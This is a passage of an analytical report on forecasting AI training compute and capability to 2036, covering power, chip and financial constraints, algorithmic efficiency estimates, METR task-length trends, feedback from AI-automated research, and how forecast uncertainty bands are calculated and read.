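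The largest recent run also seems to have used less than 2.5% of the world's working capacity. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra for 100 days on chips running at 30% of their peak speed, its estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have needed about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or twice that at higher numerical precision, which is roughly 1% of working capacity in mid-2026. If that share doubled each year, a run would reach 26% in early 2031 and 100% in early 2033. Both dates are later than with a 2.5% start, but still well before 2036.

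### Power, chips, data and latency

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI examined how large a training run could be by 2030 if developers were willing to pay for it. It estimated the limit set by each of four constraints separately, using simulations whose inputs were partly informed guesses.

| Constraint | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest run it would allow (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
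| Power, many sites in the US | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Taking the constraints together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training drew 27 megawatts. It would need only about 200 times as much power, or 6 gigawatts, because Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, runs to last three times as long, and lower-precision arithmetic to halve the power needed.

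Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on computing growth. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but US transmission lines take about ten, and connecting a new plant to the grid was taking about five. Cost was a smaller obstacle, since Epoch AI estimated that power infrastructure in 2030 would cost around 40% as much as the chips. The bottlenecks for chips were advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory.

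The estimate for data has the widest range, partly because nobody knows how useful images and video are for teaching a model to reason. The estimate leaves out synthetic data, which models generate to train other models. By Epoch AI's rough calculation, training on synthetic data would double the compute a model needs, so a shortage of human text might raise demand for chips.

Latency limits how fast a company can train a model, however many chips it buys. The model processes its training data in batches, one after another, and each batch has to pass through every layer. Chips need time to exchange results at each layer, so a run of fixed length can process only a limited number of batches.

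The supply forecasts now look cautious. Epoch AI's central figures implied that the largest US company would have about 10 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2030. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast is "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. The median chip forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents for one training run implies a world total of nearly 400 million. Companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and if that stock grows 2.6-fold a year, it will pass 400 million in early 2029.

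Training compute is close to the path Epoch AI projected. The largest runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and growing 4-fold a year for two years would bring that to 8 × 10²⁶, slightly below the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Training compute would have to grow roughly 3.5 to 4 times a year from here to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP during 2030. Epoch AI's 2025 study gave a lower figure for 2030, 10²⁹ FLOP.

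None of this shows that scaling can continue to 2036. If training compute grew 5-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level, it would enter the latency range in 2031, pass the top of that range around the end of 2033, and reach about 90 times that by 2036. Engineers may find ways around the latency limit, such as connecting chips more directly or processing larger batches, but anyone forecasting ten years of growth at that rate is assuming that they will.

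### Lead times

In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth would slow soon because larger projects take longer. Investors don't know how much money a huge expansion will make, so they prefer to expand in stages and see the returns from each before paying for the next. The wait between stages gets longer as the stages get larger.

| Main task | Investment by one developer | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
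| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times, though in the same article it also gave a figure of eight months and said it could be four months. OpenAI then had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with longer lead times Epoch AI moved the date to about 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only about two tenfold increases, which would add about two years to lead times, so most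 of the five-year delay comes from waits accumulating as each stage starts late.

Spending has accelerated since then. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4-fold a year, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI also found that the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, more than tripling each year.

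Long lead times may still slow growth, but later than the argument suggests. Developers have avoided some delays by signing contracts years ahead without waiting to see the returns, which increases their financial risk. They have also taken over chips that other companies had already installed. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Developers can't rely on existing chips for long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and grew a third faster than the world total, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry builds, and the longest lead times, which are for new chip factories, would begin to matter.

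### Money

Fortune (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, reported that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the quarter's rate of $17 billion. Revenue grew 47% that quarter, equivalent to nearly 5-fold a year. The commitments would soon look affordable if that growth continued, but it had already slowed from 144% the quarter before.

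OpenAI's position looks weaker. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*. OpenAI disputes this and describes its revenue as "rapidly growing". Two flat months are too few to establish a trend, but OpenAI tripled its compute spending in a year, so its revenue or new investment needs to grow at roughly the same pace.

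Epoch AI projected that the cloud companies that build most of the data centres would spend $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Its *AI data centers* reported that this spending was on track to exceed the cash from the companies' operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on reserves to keep expanding, which would make the build-out more sensitive to interest rates and investors' mood.

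Long contracts make an abrupt stop less likely in the next two or three years, because companies have already promised much of the money. But they could make a later stop worse. If revenue fell short, companies would be paying for capacity they didn't need and would probably order very little more.

Even without a financial crisis, spending cannot grow 70% a year until 2036. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would grow to $4.9 trillion in 2030, close to 5% of today's world output, and to about $119 trillion by 2036, more than today's entire world output. If spending levelled off, better chips would still increase the capacity added each year, but only about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

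### Disruption in Taiwan, export controls and an agreed slowdown

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including nearly all of Nvidia's. A war, blockade or major earthquake could stop deliveries. If world capacity stood still for a year and then returned to growing 2.6-fold annually, it would remain 2.6 times below its old path. The random walk represents such a pause fairly well, as a single lasting shock. It would represent the destruction of factories less well. New ones take four to five years to build, so capacity could stand still for four years and end up about 46 times below its old path.

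Such an event would affect some countries more than others. In the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) reported research showing that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption in the chip supply chain.

Export controls affect where chips go more than how many are made. About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If the United States blocked every sale to China, other buyers would probably take most of the chips, because demand for AI services has been growing much faster than supply. Smugglers also evade the controls, and trade data suggest that they moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. A forecast of China's capacity should therefore have a much wider range than a forecast of the world's.

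Companies or governments could also agree to slow AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their chips, let an auditor check the figures, and limit the share used to make models more capable. In its example, a company cuts that share from 64% of its compute to 19% and uses more for serving customers and for safety research. This would reduce the compute available for training and experiments by a factor of 3.4, equivalent to about nine months of growth at 5-fold a year. The number of chips could keep rising, so such an agreement would separate growth in chips from growth in the compute used to improve models, which forecasters often treat as one trend. Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

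### What could raise growth

The best-supported reason computing growth could speed up is rising AI revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the early months of the year, according to Epoch AI. Both increases suggest that customers would have bought more computing if they could. The potential market is also large. Workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year, as Epoch AI points out, so investors could justify spending trillions on AI that did even a modest fraction of their work. If AI made the whole economy grow much faster, they could justify spending even more.

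AI tools might also improve chips by shortening the design process and finding designs that people would miss. If they raised the growth in price-performance from 49% to 100% a year, the gain over ten years would be about 1,000-fold instead of 54-fold, or about 19 times as much compute for the same money. But if the theoretical limit is near a 50-fold improvement, faster design would mostly get chips to that limit sooner, in less than six years. New chips also have to be manufactured, and better designs wouldn't make factories much faster to build. Robots and AI planning might speed up construction, although Epoch AI calls this very speculative.

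Other gains would happen only once. Google's TPU v6e chips deliver about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip bought in late 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, partly because Google pays close to production cost while Nvidia's customers pay a large profit margin. A wider move to chips like these would increase capacity. That move may have begun, since the total computing power of Google chips shipped by its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Chipmakers could also switch production from phone and laptop chips to AI chips. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that giving all of TSMC's most advanced production to AI would allow training runs about ten times larger by 2030.

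A government crash programme would add less than it once would have. Epoch AI calculated that a US project on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing $244 billion a year for three years, could train a model with 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP about two years ahead of trend. Private companies now spend about three times that much annually. A government could still carry out an unusually large training run by pooling chips from several companies, but later runs would then have less room to grow by using a larger share of the available chips.

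AI that automates AI research could change the growth rate of capability much more directly, without waiting for factories.

### Whether the range is lopsided

The paths below illustrate what these breaks could do to training compute over ten years. They form a scenario range, with no probabilities attached.

| Growth from late 2026 | Increase after ten years |
|---|---|
| 5× a year for three years, then 7× | 100 million-fold |
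| 5× a year throughout | 9.8 million-fold |
| 5× for three years, then 2.5× | 76,000-fold |
| 5× for three years, 2.5× for three, then 1.5× | 10,000-fold |
| 2.5× for three years, then 1.5× | 270-fold |

Computing power is much more likely to fall below a forecast of steady 5-fold annual growth than to exceed it. Once training runs stop getting longer and stop using a growing share of computing capacity, capacity itself has to grow 5-fold a year. With price-performance improving 49% a year, spending would have to multiply by 3.4 each year. If that began in 2030, annual spending in 2036 would be more than a hundred times today's world economic output. Steady 5-fold growth to 2036 therefore needs an economic transformation, much faster progress in chips, or both, so it belongs near the top of the forecast range. A range centred on it on a logarithmic scale would put half its probability on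 outcomes that need even larger changes.

A better central estimate is somewhere near the 76,000-fold path, where training compute keeps its pace for a few years and then grows with capacity. The range around that estimate is much closer to symmetric, with steady 5-fold growth ending about 130 times higher and an investment boom that fades early ending nearly 300 times lower. The higher outcomes depend mostly on AI enlarging the economy that pays for it, which has no precedent in the data. The lower outcomes require only a familiar setback, such as investors losing patience, so they probably deserve somewhat more weight.

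The near-term range for installed capacity is more balanced, because the limits on a single training run don't apply to it. Until about 2030, strong demand and signed contracts offset the risks from finance and Taiwan. Later, the size of the economy lowers this range too, unless AI has made the economy much larger by then.

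## From computing power to AI capability

Even a perfect forecast of training compute would not be enough to predict what AI models will be able to do in 2036. Better algorithms and training data let developers get more out of each FLOP, and nobody knows precisely how fast algorithms and data will improve. Forecasters also have to estimate how much the resulting effective compute will raise test scores, and how well those scores correspond to useful work. Each step adds error, so a forecast of AI capability is less certain than the forecast of computing power it is based on.

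### How fast algorithms improve

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Much later work relied on their estimate. They gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on tests of next-word prediction. They then fitted a formula in which a model's errors fall as its size, the amount of text it trains on, and the year increase, with the year standing in for better methods. The fit implied that better methods alone halved the compute needed for a given result every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is equivalent to doubling effective compute over the same period.

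*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates. It gave half the weight to an estimate of how quickly trained models became cheaper to run at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware. It gave the other half to three estimates of training efficiency, including the 8.4-month figure.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | 95% range | Gain after ten years | Range after ten years |
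|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.4× | 20,000× | 340× to 110 million× |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× | 10,000× | 67× to 590 million× |

The central figures hardly differ, but the newer range is wider. Tadepalli gave the most weight to an imprecise estimate based on the prices of a few open models over about a year and a half. The range covers the uncertainty within each source but not the disagreement between sources. One source gives an improvement of 3.2 times a year, while another gives only 1.1 times because it counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of computing.

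Other estimates are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who also worked on the 2024 paper, gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. His guess includes post-training, the later training that teaches a model skills such as step-by-step reasoning. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* concerns models that match an earlier model's score with the least compute.

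Estimates of how fast efficiency improves can depend as much on the method as on the data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, on one scale. According to Epoch AI, three ways of using this work to estimate efficiency growth gave rates of 6, 10 and 20 times a year. Over ten years, the highest rate would produce about 170,000 times as much effective compute as the lowest.

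Researchers need to know each model's training compute, ability and release date. Companies often keep training compute secret, and benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful measures of ability. This leaves so few usable models that one odd pair can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute, which works out to a 244 million-fold improvement a year. Ho also admits that one of his papers treated all companies' methods as equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill of MIT has argued that this could have made the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

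### Combining the errors

Effective compute is the product of two uncertain quantities:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition, so the errors add too. If they are independent, their variances add, and the widths of the two ranges combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle:

combined width = √(compute width² + efficiency width²)

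The ten-year compute forecast in the earlier worked example was uncertain by a factor of 80 either way, or 1.9 orders of magnitude. The 2024 efficiency range spans 5.5 orders of magnitude after ten years, or about 2.75 either way, which is a factor of 560. The combined uncertainty is √(1.9² + 2.75²) = 3.34 orders of magnitude either way, a factor of about 2,200. An error of 45,000, the product of 80 and 560, would require both forecasts to miss by the full amount in the same direction. With the 2026 efficiency range, the combined factor is about 9,000.

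Most of the uncertainty comes from algorithmic progress. Knowing future training compute exactly would cut the factor of 2,200 only to 560, while knowing algorithmic progress exactly would cut it to 80. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the efficiency ranges reflect doubt about past growth and leave out future surprises.

The errors may not be independent either. Language models switched from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer after 2017. In one experiment, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the same result at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to this change. Some of the apparently steady progress from new ideas may therefore come from using an old idea at a larger scale, and it would shrink if compute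 growth slowed. A correlation of 0.5 between the two errors would raise the combined factor from 2,200 to about 11,000. The experiments used no more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, though, so nobody knows how strong this effect is in frontier models.

Some errors in estimates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency cancel out. Researchers infer efficiency partly from their estimates of training compute, so if they underestimate the compute behind new models, they overestimate algorithmic progress, and their figure for effective compute is still about right. This makes past growth in effective compute easier to measure than either of its parts, but unexpected developments can still make a forecast wrong.

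### From effective compute to longer tasks

METR tests AI agents on software and research tasks that skilled people have also been timed doing. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with 50% probability. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds, and GPT-5, from 2025, had one of about three hours.

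METR found that the time horizon of frontier models doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onward. Over ten years, the slower rate would multiply the time horizon by about 400,000 and the faster rate by about 250 million. A forecaster's choice of starting year can therefore change the forecast by a factor of about 600.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how much a slowdown in compute would delay this progress. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on how much compute a company uses for experiments, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. Once this process settles down, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to that of experimental compute. If training and experiments take steady shares of research compute,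 then

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimated c from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025.

The projection of future compute uses OpenAI's own spending forecasts to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that compute keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate after that, and that the amount of computation each dollar buys improves as before. In this scenario, compute growth slows from about 2028, and AI agents can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

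A slowdown in growth delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 is delayed by one year, and one due at the start of 2033 is delayed by five.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between training compute and time horizon on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. On logarithmic axes, time horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with a slope of about 0.45. At that slope, ten times as much effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times longer.

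Because the slope is below 1, an uncertainty of a factor of 2,200 in effective compute becomes a factor of about 33 in task length. But the slope is also uncertain. If effective compute grew a billionfold in ten years, a slope of 0.35 instead of 0.45 would make the time horizon about eight times shorter. The line also seemed to level off slightly at the top, and when Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

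The weakest assumption is that algorithmic progress depends only on compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a burst of progress in which AI systems doing research improve software without extra chips. When they added human staff to the model, halving compute growth still cut growth in the time horizon by about 45%. But AI labour could grow much faster than a company's workforce, so this check doesn't remove the problem.

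The historical data can't establish whether growth in compute caused the growth in task length. Both grew steadily, so the ratio of their growth rates was constant, but that would be true of any two steady trends. The speed-up in METR's figures since 2023 is also hard to reconcile with a model that assumes steady growth in task length.

### From test scores to real work

METR's tasks have automatic scoring, a clear goal and little outside context. Tadepalli reports that METR rates each task on sixteen features that make real work messy, and that the average score is 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. In the 2025 talk *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, Becker discussed expert software development, messy data and physical production as work that such measurements miss.

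Long tasks are also scarce. The set METR released in January 2026 included 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, but only five of them had times from people who had completed them. The longest measured time was 18.5 hours, so a forecast about one-month tasks concerns work far longer than anything in the measured data.

The length of the tasks AI can complete also depends on how reliable it must be. GPT-5 could finish three-hour tasks about half the time, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives only about 30 minutes for tasks that AI systems completed 80% of the time. A model that succeeds half the time may be good enough for a company that can check the results cheaply, but useless for the same job at a company that can't.

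A single score can also hide large differences between skills. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's overall and mathematics indexes, but scored 164 for software engineering against Claude Fable 5.1's 167, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Benchmarks also soon need replacing, and joining new tests to old ones adds more error to forecasts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that models took only months to master tests that their designers had expected to stay difficult for years.

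How much work AI does depends partly on its cost, which test scores don't measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of achieving a given score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about 3. A model that is too expensive for a task today may be worth using a year later, even if its score stays the same.

Direct evidence from real work is better, but there is little of it. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, completed very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. METR's faster trend would lengthen the time horizon about sevenfold in a year. The two measures are not on the same scale, so their different growth rates don't show that real work is lagging, but forecasters can't assume that the two will rise together.

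### Are ten-year forecasts less reliable than they were?

All these errors existed in 2016. The argument that ten-year forecasts have become less reliable since then rests on four claims:

1. AI now does a growing share of AI research.
2. This speeds up AI progress, so progress affects its own growth rate.
3. Small differences in the strength of this feedback lead to very different outcomes within ten years.
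4. Companies disclose too little for outsiders to measure the feedback well.

The evidence that AI is doing a growing share of AI research comes mainly from Anthropic. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's September 2026 estimate that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. The share was below 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but Claude did none of the measured work without people. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and used Claude to rate how far AI had automated them. So large an increase in six months is hard to dismiss, but Claude's ratings of its own role are weak evidence for the exact figure.

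It is harder to establish whether this has made progress faster. After the eleven-week investigation that Cotra discussed, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

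Researchers also disagree about how much faster people must work to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates about 5 times faster, or about 8 times based on its reading of another group's model. Anthropic's estimate implied roughly 40 times. Faster work may simply move the delay elsewhere. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

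*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) explains why feedback could become much stronger. It argues that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. AI's faster growth makes little difference while AI does a small part of the research. Once AI does about as much as people, total research effort starts to grow at close to AI's rate.

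### Why small differences in feedback matter

The strength of the feedback depends on the returns to research, r. If doubling all the research done so far doubles AI's efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples AI's efficiency, r is 2. The table below uses a simple version of this model, in which AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips and the first doubling of efficiency takes one year. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of research AI does per year, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

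| Returns, r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Efficiency gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 70× |
| 0.9 | 8% longer | 200× |
| 1.0 | The same | 1,000× |
| 1.1 | 6% shorter | 32,000× |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter | Infinite before year eight |

An infinite result means the model is no longer realistic, since some physical limit would prevent it. The lower rows still show how sensitive the outcome is to r, since raising it from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the ten-year gain about 160-fold. Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, so the data don't even show whether progress would speed up or slow down.

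Tadepalli's full model adds a second condition. AI does not yet do all the research, so it must take over the remaining tasks quickly enough that the work left to people does not hold back the rest. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, meaning a self-sustaining acceleration with no additional chips or people. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The poorly measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore makes capability forecasts less certain in two ways, since it affects effective compute and largely determines whether the feedback can sustain itself.

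There are good reasons to expect weaker feedback. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that companies need for experiments. Phil Trammell argues in a report for Epoch AI that millions of AI researchers might also struggle to divide up their work and combine the results. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho expects shortages of compute to prevent an explosion, but still gives about a 15% chance that software efficiency would rise 100,000-fold in one year if AI automated the research. That chance is large enough to matter in a ten-year forecast.

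### Less disclosure, but better data

Outsiders know less about individual AI models than they did, but they are starting to learn more about how companies develop them. Estimates of recent training compute have become less reliable. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8 times a year for its growth between 2022 and 2024, which is wide because informal guesses make up most of the data on the largest runs. METR's investigation of Anthropic was a new kind of access, although METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic made METR redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public figures on automation, oversight and the use of compute.

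People who think forecasting has become easier can point to longer data series, published plans for data centres, and fairly steady aggregate trends. Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the pace of algorithmic progress at several dates between 2016 and 2020 and found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, although they had too little data to rule out a smaller one.

These replies are strong for forecasts two or three years ahead but weaker for 2036, because today's construction plans don't reach that far and AI is changing the research process behind the older trends.

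### What recent surprises reveal

In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, experienced forecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The forecasters were badly wrong over only three years, but they made their forecasts before AI did much AI research, so their error is evidence that AI capability was already hard to predict, not that it has become harder. Steady improvement can also surprise people when it crosses a threshold such as a gold medal.

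Claude Fable 5.2 is a more direct test. It scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above both the previous record of 169 and the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. The model came from the company where METR had found an acceleration, so the result fits the feedback argument. But Bogaart and colleagues call it "just one data point", and the measurement is not exact. Epoch AI's score for GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 in September to 169 in November, a change more than half as large as Fable 5.2's lead.

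The index is also weaker evidence of steady progress than it first appears. Its growth rate had already increased after companies introduced reasoning models in late 2024, so its short history includes at least one trend break. Earlier in 2026, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the strong results of Anthropic's Mythos model might come from an unusually large increase in training compute. METR's later findings make that a less likely explanation for Anthropic's overall progress.

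Ten-year forecasts of AI capability have probably become less reliable, though the case that forecasts of computing power have too is much weaker. Feedback has made very fast progress plausible within ten years, but a slowdown is still possible. The evidence does not establish that today's forecasts will have larger errors than those made in 2016, because forecasters then also failed to foresee much of what followed. They may have been less aware than today's forecasters of how uncertain they should have been.

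Informed people's forecasts of AI progress now differ by about a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

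Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil's standard may be stricter than Patel's, since full automation could also require machines to do physical work. But Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. If such an explosion also led quickly to full automation, about 20% of the probability in Erdil's forecast would fall in the next two years and only 30% in the eleven years after that.

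## How uncertainty bands are calculated, drawn and read

Erdil's forecast has a cluster of probability in the next two years and spreads the rest over decades. A shaded band around a single line would represent it poorly, because the shading would look just as solid over the dates Erdil considers unlikely as over the likely ones. Most charts of AI computing still use such a band. Forecasters calculate these bands in at least five ways, which can give very different widths for the same trend, although the shading looks the same.

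### Five things a shaded band can show

Many bands show a confidence interval for the slope, which is a range for the past growth rate. The forecaster draws one line at the fastest rate in the interval and another at the slowest, then shades the space between them. The 95% on the label describes the method. *Enhancing Uncertainty Communication in Time Series Predictions* (Karagappa, Kaur Betz and colleagues, 2024) explains that if researchers took twenty independent samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about nineteen of the intervals would contain the true value. People often take the 95% to be the probability that the true value lies inside this particular interval, but that defines a different statistic, the credible interval. On either reading, the range covers the growth rate, not the compute of any future model.

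A prediction interval, such as those in the earlier worked example, gives a range for a future value. It accounts for later scatter or shocks as well as uncertainty about the slope, so it is wider than a band based on slope uncertainty alone.

Other bands come from simulations. The forecaster gives each input a range of possible values, and a computer draws one value for each, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. Sorting the results gives percentiles. The 10th percentile, for example, is the value that a tenth of the results fall below. The band reflects uncertainty only in the inputs that the forecaster allowed to vary.

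A scenario range, like the earlier one for training compute, is only as wide as the low and high cases that the forecaster chooses.

A spread of expert opinion can show how much experts disagree or how unsure each of them is. Suppose one expert expects the largest training cluster of 2030 to cost $20 billion, with an 80% range of $10–40 billion, and another expects $200 billion, with an 80% range of $100–400 billion. Their central estimates span $20–200 billion. Averaging the ends of their ranges on a logarithmic scale gives about $32–126 billion, which excludes both central estimates.

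| Band | What it leaves out | Usual shape on a logarithmic plot |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval for the slope | Future shocks, scatter around the line, trend breaks | A wedge with straight edges |
| Prediction interval | Trend breaks, and errors in the choice of model | An even strip for a fixed line; for a random walk, a band that opens quickly and then widens more steadily |
| Percentiles of a simulation | Anything the forecaster held fixed or did not include | Any shape, often lopsided |
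| Scenario range | Probabilities | Whatever paths the forecaster chose, often with bends |
| Spread of expert opinion | Mistakes that the experts share | Separate bars at the dates they considered, sometimes joined up |

The wedge has straight edges because each edge assumes a steady growth rate from the same starting point, and steady growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. If the forecaster fits a line to many data points instead of starting from the latest one, the band for the line is narrowest in the middle of the data and widens toward both ends.

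### Reconstructing a band from its inputs

Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, projected training compute into the 2040s for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. The projection starts with OpenAI's GPT-4, which used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022. It then applies a doubling time of 7.0 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.7 to 8.6 months, which Epoch AI had estimated from 47 large models trained between 2015 and 2023. Anyone can redraw the band from these figures. If D is the doubling time in months, then t years after 2022

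training compute = 2.1 × 10²⁵ × 2^(12t/D)

A doubling time of 5.7 months gives 4.21 doublings in two years, and one of 8.6 months gives 2.79. The difference is 1.42 doublings, so the upper edge of the band is 2^1.42, or about 2.7, times the lower edge. After ten years the difference is 7.1 doublings, and the upper edge is about 137 times the lower edge.

| Year | Lower edge (FLOP) | Central line | Upper edge | Upper ÷ lower | The same ratio with yearly shocks added |
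|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 | 19 |
| 2027 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 8.0 × 10²⁷ | 3.1 × 10²⁸ | 12 | 150 |
| 2032 | 3.3 × 10²⁹ | 3.0 × 10³⁰ | 4.6 × 10³¹ | 137 | 2,700 |
| 2036 | 1.6 × 10³¹ | 3.5 × 10³² | 1.6 × 10³⁴ | 980 | 23,000 |

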